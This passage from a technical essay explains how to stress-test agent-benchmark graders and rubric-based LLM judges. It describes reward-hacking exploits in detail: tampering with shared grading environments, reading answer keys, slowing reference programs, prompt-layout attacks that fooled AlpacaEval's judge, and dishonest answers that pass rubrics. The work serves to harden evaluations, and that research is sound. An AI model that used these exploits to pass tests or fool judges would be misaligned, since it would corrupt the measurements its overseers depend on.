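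The three researchers acknowledge that the gated score measures whether the gate's record of the plan is correct. They confirmed this with a reference agent, which succeeded in all 200 test episodes but failed in all 15 episodes where they deliberately corrupted the program that tracks the plan.

A gated score can be a fair measure of a whole product if customers get the gate along with the model. But it is a poor basis for comparing models, and it may not be comparable with scores from elsewhere. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the same type of gate raised Qwen3-235B's score from 0.39 to 0.54. To measure what the model contributes, a designer can run the always-proceed agent behind the same gate.

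### When refusing is the right answer

Now suppose that the customer's ticket doesn't allow changes. The agent should leave the booking alone, charge nothing and explain why. A rubric might have three criteria: the booking still shows Thursday (weight 5), the account shows no new charge (weight 3), and the message gives the right reason (weight 2). The null agent meets the first two and scores 0.8.

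Some of this credit is defensible. The booking and the account are as they should be, and an agent that wrongly changed the flight would have done more harm. The null agent should therefore score well if the rubric is meant to measure harm, but not if it is meant to measure whether agents can apply the fare rules, which the null agent never read.

One remedy is to give credit for a refusal only if the agent gives the right reason. In the flight example, the designer could multiply the total score by the verdict on the third criterion. The null agent would then get 0, an agent that refuses and explains would get 1, and one that explains correctly but mistakenly charges a fee would get 0.7.

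Bathla requires a correct reason for every refusal in his benchmark. Of his 55 travel tasks, 17 have no valid plan, so a grader that accepted any refusal would give the always-refuse agent 31%, which is above his ceiling. The payment tasks include seven requests for money, of which six are scams and one is genuine. An agent that declined all seven would be right six times even if it could not recognise a scam. However, an agent can guess the reason when there are only a few options, so designers should also test an agent that always refuses and gives the most common reason.

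Another remedy is to check the log for evidence that the agent looked at the ticket before refusing. This excludes the null agent, but an always-refuse agent could pass by opening the ticket and ignoring its contents. The check can also wrongly fail a good agent that skips the lookup because the customer has already pasted the fare conditions into the chat. A correct reason is therefore usually better evidence than a lookup, although some workplaces require the lookup for its own sake. A bank, for instance, may want its staff to check a customer's identity even when they will refuse the request.

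Pairing each forbidden request with a similar permitted one also helps. The always-refuse agent then fails the permitted request in every pair, and the always-proceed agent fails the forbidden one.

### Subtracting the floor

When a benchmark is already in use and its null score is above zero, analysts can rescale the results. Write S for the agent's score, S_null for the null agent's and S_ref for the reference agent's. The floor-adjusted score is

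A = (S − S_null) / (S_ref − S_null)

The null agent gets 0 and the reference agent gets 1. If the null agent scores 0.20, the reference agent 0.95 and a model 0.50, then

A = (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

The model's score is 40% of the way from the score for doing nothing to the score for a known correct solution. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree, corrects for chance agreement in a similar way.

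This adjustment makes an inflated score easier to interpret, but it doesn't show which agents earned their points. If the original flight example uses the weakened criterion "the account shows no wrong charge", the null agent scores 0.3. An agent that moves the booking and reports the time but forgets the fee should score 0.7, but it meets all three criteria and scores 1. Its adjusted score is (1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), which is also 1, the same as the reference agent's. The adjustment lowers the null agent's score to 0 but can't change the order of the agents, because it applies the same linear formula to all of them. Separating the reference agent from the one that forgets the fee requires a better criterion, such as "the account shows one charge of 40 euros".

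The formula also works poorly when agents can lose the points that the null agent gets for free. On τ-bench's airline tasks, if the reference agent scores 1, the GPT-4o agent gets

A = (0.35 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ −0.05

This makes the agent look slightly worse than one that does nothing, although it may have solved more than half of the tasks that need a change. Separate scores for those tasks and for tasks that call for a refusal are more informative. Readers can compare an agent with trivial agents only if designers publish the trivial agents' scores. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to KernelBench and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and both failed the item on publishing these scores.

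A high floor also magnifies noise. If Bathla's careless baseline serves as the floor for the GST tasks, only 10 of the 50 tasks lie between it and a perfect score. Solving one more task then raises a model's raw score by 0.02 but its adjusted score by 0.10. Haiku's adjusted score of 0.20 would fall to zero if the model failed two more tasks.

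## Adversarial agents against programmed graders

The null agent and the other trivial baselines earn only the points that a grader awards for little or no work. An adversarial agent looks for exploits that earn more, and the best one determines the reference agent's margin. Two common weaknesses of programmed graders are that they apply their tests literally and that they often run on a machine the agent was free to alter.

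### Scripted exploits and models that search

The simplest adversarial agent is a script that carries out one exploit, such as announcing a flight change it never made. It costs almost nothing to run and does the same thing every time, so designers can rerun it after every change to the grader. But it tests only for the flaw its author had in mind.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in environments that change while they work, describes a systematic way to write such scripts. It alters the reference solution's actions in ways known either to keep the solution correct or to make it wrong. A sound grader should still pass the solution after harmless alterations and fail it after harmful ones, so the method tests for both false fails and false passes.

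A model told to search for exploits costs more and behaves differently on each run, but it can find flaws that nobody suspected. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, runs such agents on candidate tasks before release. It found and patched 12 exploits this way, and it repeats the search as agent software changes. Designers can save each exploit as a scripted, permanent test.

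Another option is to give a model a description of a known exploit and let it work out the details. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, collected 15 such ideas from public reports about KernelBench and tried them on one matrix-multiplication task, which has the same grader as the other 99 tasks at its level. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 62% of 133 attempts with a hint and in 76% of 49 attempts without one. The unprotected grader was so weak that the model did better when it could choose its own exploit. But on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, hints raised the success rate from 39% to about 50%.

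Collections of known exploits can go out of date quickly, so a grader that withstands nearly every exploit in one can still be open to new ones. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved grading to a fresh machine that receives only the agent's output files. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in exploiting the grader fell from 88.2% to 3.9% with hints about known exploits, but only from 43.5% to 19.9% without hints.

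### What makes an attack fair

An exploit counts against a rubric only if a real agent could have used it. Anyone who edits the scoring program can give themselves full marks, but that doesn't show the rubric is flawed.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* therefore requires each attack to start the benchmark through its official entry point and to use the default agent program or a minimal one. Nobody may change the benchmark beforehand. An attack can use only information that a model would see during a normal evaluation and actions that a model could take.

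These rules separate *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a score without doing the task, from what Zhong and colleagues call developer-assisted cheating, in which a developer secretly gives the agent the answers. A better grader can prevent reward hacking, but stopping a developer who controls the program that runs the evaluation requires another remedy, such as having an outsider run the tests.

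Some attacks are borderline. In part of the WebArena attack in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the program that stands in for the tested model also answers the calls meant for the judge. A developer could set up an evaluation this way, but a model could not do so from inside a run, so this part seems to break the paper's rules. The case against WebArena doesn't rest on this part alone, because the audit also found that agents could reach the expected answers.

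A fair attack must also leave the task undone, and it is sometimes hard to decide whether it has. A few KernelBench submissions ran 10 to 12 times faster by using less precise arithmetic, which Zhong and colleagues thought was arguably legitimate. In their final tests, they counted only speed-ups of at least 12 times as exploits.

### Attackers who can read the grader

A *blind* attacker sees the instruction and the working environment, as a real agent would. Designers can also give an attacker a read-only copy of the grader's source code, so it can target particular checks instead of guessing them.

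Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench task 046, which asks for a fast program to compute averages over blocks of a three-dimensional array. The score depends on

speed-up = (running time of the reference) / (running time of the submission)

An agent can raise this ratio by making its own program faster or by making the reference slower. It could slow the reference because the grader ran both programs in the same process, where one could interfere with the other. Attackers who could read the source found this flaw twice, and one submission got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No attacker used it in 49 blind attempts on the task, though some may have succeeded in other ways. Zhong and colleagues point out that a blind attacker could in principle have got the same idea from the formula.

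Zeng and colleagues made a broader comparison, with three attempts per task for each attacker. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first with the agent and grader on a shared machine and then with the grader isolated:

| Benchmark and attacker | Shared, blind | Shared, with source | Isolated, blind | Isolated, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 | 82.4 | 19.9 | 89.9 |
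| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 | 99.3 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 83.3 | 19.9 | 78.4 |
| KernelBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 | 98.1 | 3.1 | 92.5 |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 | 64.2 | 1.3 | 74.2 |

Isolation almost eliminated blind attacks on KernelBench, but attackers with the source code did about as well as before. This is probably because blind attackers mostly tampered with the machine, which isolation prevents, while attackers with the source code could also exploit weak checks that remained in the grader.

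The blind rate is the better guide to what a current agent would do in a normal evaluation, and the rate with the source is closer to a worst case. The worst case can occur in practice, since the graders of many benchmarks are public and a model may have seen them in training, or an agent may find the grader during the run. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the 3,632 successful exploits from an audit by the same group. None of the attackers received the grader's source, but 529 of the exploits involved reading the grader's code or an answer key.

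### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

BenchJack, the auditing system in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, has full access to the source code while searching for an exploit, but the finished exploit must follow the rules for a fair attack. It runs a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code in the published audit, through three stages.

In the first stage, the agent finds the evaluation's official entry point, the scoring code, the task files and the environment in which agents run. It then marks every point where something an agent controls, such as a file, a log or a message, reaches the grader. It also lists all the tasks so that it can later record which ones each flaw affects.

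In the second stage, the agent scans the benchmark for eight classes of design error and records the location, severity and affected tasks for each flaw it finds. Standard code-analysis tools help with errors that have a recognisable form, such as a grader that runs an agent's text as code, but are little help with errors of logic, which the agent has to find by reading.

In the third stage, the agent builds an exploit, runs it through the official entry point and revises it until it passes as many tasks as possible within the rules. BenchJack also uses this process to confirm its findings, because a high score for an agent that solved nothing is easy to verify, while it can be hard to tell from the code alone whether a suspected flaw matters.

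The eight classes come from earlier incidents of reward hacking:

| Class | Design error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | the agent and grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | SWE-bench Verified restores its own test files before grading but keeps other files that the agent added |
| Answers within reach | the agent can get hold of the answer key | one part of NetArena, a benchmark of network management, has all 5,000 answers in a public repository |
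| Running the agent's input | the grader executes text that the agent supplied | AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, does this with some answers to its database questions |
| Open judge prompt | nothing separates the agent's text from the judge's instructions | WebArena inserts the agent's answer directly into the judge's prompt |
| Loose text matching | the grader looks for the right text and ignores everything around it | many WebArena tasks accept a long list that happens to include the answer |
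| Gaps in the scoring logic | the scoring program checks something other than success | MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, does not treat a crash during scoring as a failure |
| Trust in the agent's output | the grader accepts a result that the agent could have written itself | FrontierSWE, a set of hard programming tasks, reads the final score from a place where the agent can write |
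| Excess permissions | the agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench's database environment runs with administrator rights |

Some of these flaws don't earn an agent points by themselves. Excess permissions, for example, mainly make other flaws more damaging. The classes also overlap. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* lists the SWE-bench Verified flaw under poor isolation in one place and under trust in the agent's output in another, so the counts for each class are only approximate.

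### Why one shared flaw matters more than many small ones

The audit covered ten benchmarks with 8,614 tasks in total: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, MLE-bench, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, WebArena, NetArena and AgentBench. BenchJack found 219 flaws. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks, so an agent that solved every task could score only slightly higher. On AgentBench, BenchJack passed all the database tasks but scored below 90% overall, because the tasks differ so much that an exploit for one kind may not work on another.

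If each of the 219 flaws had affected one task, and no two had affected the same task, only 2.5% of the tasks would have been exploitable. To see how the scores got so high, write T_j for the set of tasks that flaw j affects, and N for the number of tasks in a benchmark. With m flaws,

exploitable share = |T_1 ∪ T_2 ∪ … ∪ T_m| / N

Most of the flaws that BenchJack found affected either one task or every task in the benchmark. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, 50 flaws that each affect a different task make 10% of the tasks exploitable, but a single flaw in the program that runs every test and collects the results makes all of them exploitable.

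Shared flaws are also easier to exploit. An agent that can rewrite its own test results doesn't need to understand the task, so the same exploit works on every task. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main exploit relied on poor isolation, trust in the agent's output, or both. There were more gaps in the scoring logic than isolation failures, but an attacker usually has to work out a separate exploit for each gap. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of a benchmark's weakness, and designers should report how many tasks each flaw affects.

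The exploitable share is also a minimum, because a better attack may work on more tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an earlier exploit agent from the Berkeley group scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld. BenchJack later raised the OSWorld score above 90%.

### Attacking 1,968 tasks without the source

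Zhong and colleagues audited five collections of command-line tasks with blind attackers. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were each given the task and told to pass the grader without solving the task. They found 323 of the 1,968 tasks (16%) exploitable.

Bercovich and colleagues report that the attackers first made over 40,000 attempts with several models and versions of the instruction, which yielded 395 suspect tasks. The attackers then made more attempts on each suspect task. The share of exploitable tasks ranged from 13% in the smallest collection to 24% in Terminal-Bench-Pro.

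An attacker told to cheat may still pass by solving the task, so a judge read each of the 4,848 passing runs and classified 75% of them as exploits. This figure doesn't apply to passing runs in general, because the attackers were trying to cheat on tasks that already looked weak. Zhong and colleagues then checked the first 49 environments where the judge had found at least one exploit, and found no false alarms. This check supports the count of exploitable tasks, but it didn't test whether the judge missed exploits among the 1,216 runs it classified as honest.

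The models differed greatly in how often they solved the task instead of cheating. In Bercovich and colleagues' figures, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its second-stage runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. An honest solution doesn't show whether the grader accepts dishonest ones. Opus exploited the grader in 45% of its runs, but without the judge that figure would have appeared to be 87%, because the honest solutions would have been counted too.

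In 62% of the exploits, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real working logic. One task asked for a program that diagnoses disks from their raw data. The names of the test files indicated which disks were healthy, so an agent could produce the right reports without looking at the data. In another task, the grader searched a configuration file for a required setting but didn't check that the setting was active. The reference agent would pass both tasks, and the null agent would probably fail both, so neither agent would have exposed these task-specific faults.

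Published counts of exploitable tasks vary. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from their exploitable tasks but not from their total of 1,968 tasks, which includes 108 duplicates. Dividing their 323 exploitable tasks by the 1,860 distinct tasks gives 17%. Bercovich and colleagues count 331 exploitable tasks, and Zeng and colleagues count 409, or 22%. All three papers report 3,632 exploits, so the differences probably come from how they confirmed and merged tasks, not from new attacks.

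The results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, vary even more. Zhong and colleagues found 15% of the tasks exploitable, Zeng and colleagues found 53%, and BenchJack found nearly all. BenchJack could read the source and found an isolation failure that affects every task, while the blind models mostly found exploits specific to one task. A designer who had seen only the 15% figure might have repaired 13 tasks and left the shared flaw in place.

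Newer attackers may also find more exploits. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 exploited 87% of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in three blind attempts with the original grading. The tasks and instructions differed from those in the earlier audit, so the two results don't allow a clean comparison of models, but they are a reason to repeat an audit when stronger models appear.

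### Screening tasks for training

Faulty graders do more harm in training, because a model rewarded for an exploit learns to repeat it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company screened several million candidate tasks for Beam, its open-weight model, and kept nearly one million.

For command-line tasks, a reference script had to score 1 in all five of its runs, and a do-nothing script had to score 0 in all five. An adversarial agent then tried to get full marks with an incorrect or insufficient solution. It had a list of known types of reward hacking and instructions to try different approaches. Reflection discarded every task that this agent exploited.

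Discarding a flawed task is simpler than repairing it, and a developer with millions of candidate tasks can spare the ones it discards. The designers of an 89-task benchmark usually have too few tasks to do this. Discarding tasks could also change what the benchmark measures, since the discarded tasks would tend to be those whose results are hard to check.

Reflection used a judge to screen programming tasks. Before seeing the hidden tests or the reference solution, the judge listed the requirements that followed from the instruction and the starting code. For each requirement, it then looked for a test that would catch a violation, and it tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass. A bypass counted only if a solver could have found it from the information available during the task. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues' attackers with source access were told to ignore any exploit that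 a blind agent had almost no chance of finding.

In some of Reflection's programming tasks, an agent must rebuild a feature that the designers removed from working software. The original code may remain elsewhere on the machine, for instance in a compiled copy. Reflection had other adversarial agents look for such leaks and try to pass the tasks using what they found.

Screening reduces the share of exploitable tasks but rarely brings it to zero. If 20 of 100 candidate tasks are exploitable and the adversarial agent catches 16 of them, 84 tasks remain, and four of those, or about 5%, are still exploitable. Reflection kept removing tasks when new exploits appeared during training.

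### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack puts a limit on how often that attacker is likely to succeed. Let p be its chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which is small when p is large. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It is good for large n and too high for small n:

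| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 49 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A few failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a grader is robust. The automated attack program of Zhong and colleagues stops after three consecutive failures and marks the task as robust against the current attacker. Three independent failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The formula applies only loosely here because the attacker receives summaries of its earlier failures, so its attempts are not independent.

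The same formula applies to the hand check of their audit. The check found no false alarms in 49 environments, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%, or about 19 of the 323 exploitable tasks. Even this estimate assumes that the first 49 environments were typical of the rest.

On KernelBench task 046, the 49 blind attempts that missed the flaw in the speed-up ratio put an upper bound of about 6% on how often that attacker would find it. A 6% rate would still be high for training, in which a model attempts the same task many times. Reflection generated over 100 million runs on its pool of nearly one million tasks, or roughly 100 per task. At 6% per run, a model would have a 99.8% chance of finding the exploit at least once in 100 runs. At 1%, the chance would still be 63%.

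The bound also applies only to the attacker that made the attempts, with the same instructions, time limit and access. After Zeng and colleagues isolated the KernelBench grader, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 159 of its blind attempts, three on each of 53 tasks, which puts the bound on its average success rate at about 1.9%. The same model succeeded in 96.9% of attempts when it could read the source. The average can also hide differences between tasks, because three failures on any one task reveal little about that task.

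More blind attempts would have lowered the 1.9% bound without exposing the weak checks that attackers with the source found easily. Once a blind attacker has failed a few dozen times, designers will probably learn more by giving it the source or trying a different model.

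## Testing criteria that a language model judges

Moving a grader to a separate machine stops an agent from tampering with it, but it gives less protection to a criterion that a language model judges. The judge has to read what the agent wrote, so the agent can still influence the verdict by including instructions for the judge, or just by sounding convincing.

A judge may also give an agent credit for an action that the agent only claims to have taken. In the flight example, the message "your flight is now on Friday" could persuade a judge that the booking has changed. Designers can test for this with two runs that end in the same message, one in which the agent changed the booking and one in which it did nothing. If the judge gives both runs the same verdict on the booking, it is relying on the message or has no better evidence. A program that reads the database should then grade that criterion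 instead.

Verdicts can also vary when nothing in the work has changed. When *ImpossibleRubrics* repeated its evaluation of 22 rubrics under identical conditions, three of the results changed, although other models in the evaluation may have contributed to this. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a system that writes rubrics automatically, and they have its judge grade every criterion three times. Suppose that a judge gets a borderline criterion wrong with probability e each time, independently. The majority of three verdicts is then wrong with probability

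P = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

With e = 0.2, this is about 10%, half the error rate of a single verdict. But repetition only helps with random errors. A judge that misreads a criterion the same way every time will still be wrong.

### How a fixed response outscored leading models

A well-known attack on judges, from October 2024, targeted AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions such as requests for advice or short pieces of writing. The judge, a version of GPT-4, compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a reference model and picks the better one. The benchmark reports how often the tested model wins, along with a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

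Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, when the best verified result from a real model was 57.5%.

The program was like a null agent in that it ignored the task, but its text was the product of a deliberate attack:

| Fixed response | Length-controlled win rate |
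|---|---|
| Plain text that claims to deserve a high mark | under 1% |
| Text designed by hand to make the judge misread the layout of its own prompt | 76.8% |
| The same text after an automated search for a more effective version | 86.5% |

The program was therefore both a null agent and an adversarial one, since it made no attempt at the tasks but its output was designed to fool the judge. A designer who had tried only the plain texts would have concluded that the judge was sound. Zheng and colleagues assumed they could not see the test instructions, so they ran the search on a separate public set. The attack still worked on the test instructions, which means that keeping them secret would not have prevented it.

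The correction for length bias made the attack more successful. It raised the optimised text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short. Variants of the attack also matched or beat the best verified scores on two other judged benchmarks, scoring 83.0 against 82.6 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 against 8.96 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

The exact text may not work on newer judges, but the design error behind it has persisted, for instance in WebArena's open judge prompt. Some later attacks are harder to spot, such as BITE, a 2026 attack cited in *ImpossibleRubrics* that changes an answer's style but not its meaning.

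Models can also learn to mislead judges without a human attacker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier training experiment by He and colleagues in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work. Designers can include such self-praise among their scripted exploits and check that adding it to an answer doesn't change the score.

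### The worst answer that still passes

An answer can also exploit a rubric without misleading the judge, if it meets every criterion and is still bad. Designers can look for such answers in three steps:

1. Ask a capable model for the worst answer that still meets every criterion.
2. Grade the answer with the rubric to confirm that it passes.
3. Ask a judge that has not seen the rubric to compare it with an honest answer.

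If the judge in the last step prefers the honest answer, inferior work is getting full marks under the rubric. This judge should not see the rubric, because seeing it might lead the judge to overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. The judge also needs the honest answer for comparison, because a judge that has to find fault with a single answer will usually find something, however trivial.

Suppose the rubric for the airline's message to the customer requires the new departure time, the fee and a polite tone. A message could meet all three criteria but falsely state that the customer can still cancel for a full refund. A judge given the fare rules but not the rubric should rank a plain message without the false promise above it. The designer would then know that the rubric needs a criterion about false statements.

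Three recent systems for writing rubrics use parts of this test, but none of them makes the final comparison with an honest answer. The closest is RubricArmor, described in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A model writes a poor answer and names its main defect, and a judge grades the answer against each criterion. If the answer meets every criterion, a second judge sees the task, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric, and decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm. If so, another model revises the rubric.

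In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks.

To measure the quality of the finished rubrics, Yang and colleagues used nine sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair known to be better. They counted how often each rubric gave the better answer a higher score, with half credit for ties, so guessing would score 50%. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the task scored 70.11%. The best competing method scored 73.97%, and RubricArmor scored 77.09%.

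They also removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. When the attacker only described possible defects and didn't write an answer, accuracy was 71.69%, a gain of 1.6 points over the direct method. When it wrote an answer that met the rubric, but with no deliberate defect and no judge checking for defects, accuracy was 72.80%, a gain of 2.7 points. The full attack gained about 7 points. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric is therefore much less effective than making it produce a bad answer that passes.

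The size of the gain depends on the model that writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, a collection of difficult answer pairs, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. In each case the same model also acted as the attacker and the second judge, so a defect the model can't detect could survive every round. The process stops after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision, which is too few to rule out further exploits.

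Tkachenko and colleagues use a looser version, in which a weak answer can lead to new criteria even if it doesn't get full marks. Their system drafts five rubrics, chooses the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. In a step called negative probing, a model writes deliberately weak answers whose defects the rubric may miss. A reviewer that sees only the task and the answer lists the defects, and another model call turns any that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria.

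Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely the generated rubrics' ranking of answers from eight models matched the ranking from rubrics written by experts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Negative probing raised the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain from any single step in the first round, and added about four criteria to a typical rubric. After two full rounds the average was 0.428, 9% above the best competing method. This is still far from agreement with the experts, and the researchers recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

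*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a poor answer that passes a rubric to illustrate a problem, rather than as a regular test. The paper's system has a model write criteria from five points of view: a user, a subject expert, a teacher, an AI researcher and a linguist. It then combines the criteria and removes exact duplicates. In the example, the request is to analyse the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A brief overview of companies such as Apple and Amazon passed an ordinary rubric. The rubric written from several points of view included criteria for admitting that full coverage was impractical and setting a narrower scope.

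This example may involve faults in both the rubric and the judge. The ordinary rubric had no criterion for realistic limits, but it did require a list of all NASDAQ companies. If the overview covered only a few of them, the judge should have failed it on that criterion.

| System | Must the poor answer pass first? | Who decides that it is poor? | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor (Yang and colleagues) | yes | a judge without the rubric | 3.1 points more answer pairs ranked correctly than the best rival |
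| Rubricon (Tkachenko and colleagues) | no | a reviewer without the rubric | correlation with expert rankings up from 0.362 to 0.388 in this step |
| Multi-role rubrics (Fu and colleagues) | used only as an illustration | not a regular step | 3.1 to 16.4 points over the best rival on three preference benchmarks |

The gains are on different scales and tests, so they don't show which system is best. The gain for multi-role rubrics comes from the variety of viewpoints, not from attacking the rubric. All three results measure how well a rubric ranks existing answers. A rubric could rank these well and still give full marks to an answer written to exploit it.

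### Attacking rubrics on impossible questions

*ImpossibleRubrics* measures resistance to attack directly. Each of its 169 tasks has a small set of documents and a question that asks for a conclusion the documents can't support. For instance, the evidence may be insufficient, or credible sources may contradict each other. An honest answer has to explain the difficulty instead of giving the conclusion. These tasks are useful for testing rubrics because a rubric that rewards confident, complete answers will tend to reward dishonest ones.

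Each task also has a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it must not make. The evaluation has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to get the highest score, honest or not.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a fixed honest answer, without knowing which is which.
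4. A checker, also Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

The attacker has exploited the rubric if its answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One task requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A rubric from one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full credit on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, on the grounds that there were no trials. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the evidence doesn't yield a probability, scored 36.

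The researchers tested rubrics from 11 models on 150 tasks. They also report results for 45 hard tasks, on which the attacker had already exploited rubrics from at least two of three reference models. Selecting tasks in this way pushes the rates up, so the figures for the 150 tasks are a better guide to the overall level. The table shows some of the results as percentages of tasks exploited:

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
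|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| Generic rubric, the same for every task | – | 64 |
| Rubric based on the certificate | – | 0 |

The generic rubric rewards a decisive answer with good citations and penalises hedging. It was meant to be bad, yet seven of the 11 models wrote rubrics that did no better than it on the hard tasks. This may be because an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which unsupported claims to make. But that can't fully explain the result, because Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models also wrote specific criteria, and their rubrics did better than the generic one.

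The faults are concentrated in a few kinds of task. Among the 150 tasks, the attacker exploited the rubrics of three Claude models on 52 to 60% of questions with insufficient evidence, but on none of the questions with a false premise. A designer could therefore get a reassuringly low average exploitation rate from a test set with few tasks whose rubrics are often exploited.

Results also vary between rubrics by the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks the attacker exploited some of the six but not all. Each rubric should therefore be tested before it is used, even if the model that wrote it usually writes good ones.

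The researchers added a reminder to the instructions, asking three models to make sure their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence. This helped somewhat, lowering the rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was unlikely to be due to chance, before correcting for the three comparisons.

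The rubric based on the certificate had no exploits in 45 tasks, but the researchers warn that this is not independent validation. The rubric gives zero to any answer that makes a claim on the certificate's forbidden list, and the checker uses the same certificate to decide whether an answer is dishonest. If the certificate omits a false claim, both the rubric and the checker will miss it. The same problem arises when a reference solution and a grader share a mistake. The result shows that a fairly small judge can apply such a rubric consistently, although finding no exploits in 45 tasks is still compatible with a true exploit rate of about 6%.

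A rubric could also avoid exploits by rewarding every refusal to answer, so the benchmark includes 48 questions that the documents do answer. On these, rubrics from three Claude models always scored the correct answer above both an unnecessary refusal and a confident wrong answer. But the generic rubric also passed this check on the questions where the researchers tried it, so the check catches only obvious faults. They tried to make the check harder by having an attacker write a persuasive refusal for each combination of 12 questions and three rubrics. In 11 of the 36 cases, the attacker gave the correct answer instead of writing a refusal, so those cases did not test the rubric.

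In a smaller experiment without an attacker, Claude Sonnet answered 18 of the hard tasks five times each without seeing the rubric, and a rubric by Opus was used to choose the best of the five answers. The chosen answer was honest on all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer; the other five tasks had none. A rubric that is open to deliberate attack may therefore still be useful for choosing among ordinary answers, at least when there are only a few.

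### How much the result depends on the checker

A measured exploit rate depends heavily on who decides which answers are dishonest. In 2,100 recorded attacks, the checker found 522 answers that violated the certificate, and 514 of them scored at least as high as the honest answer. Comparing scores therefore almost never changed the outcome once the checker had classified an answer as dishonest.

The researchers therefore took 45 rubrics by Opus 5 and a set of attacks by GPT-5.5, kept the judge's scores, and changed only the checker:

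| Checker | Tasks exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (76%) |

All three checkers agreed on the 15 attacks that Opus 5 had flagged. The exploit rate is 33% if all three checkers must agree, 62% by majority vote, and 80% if a flag from any one of them is enough. The true rate could differ from all of these, because the checkers worked from the same certificates and might share errors.

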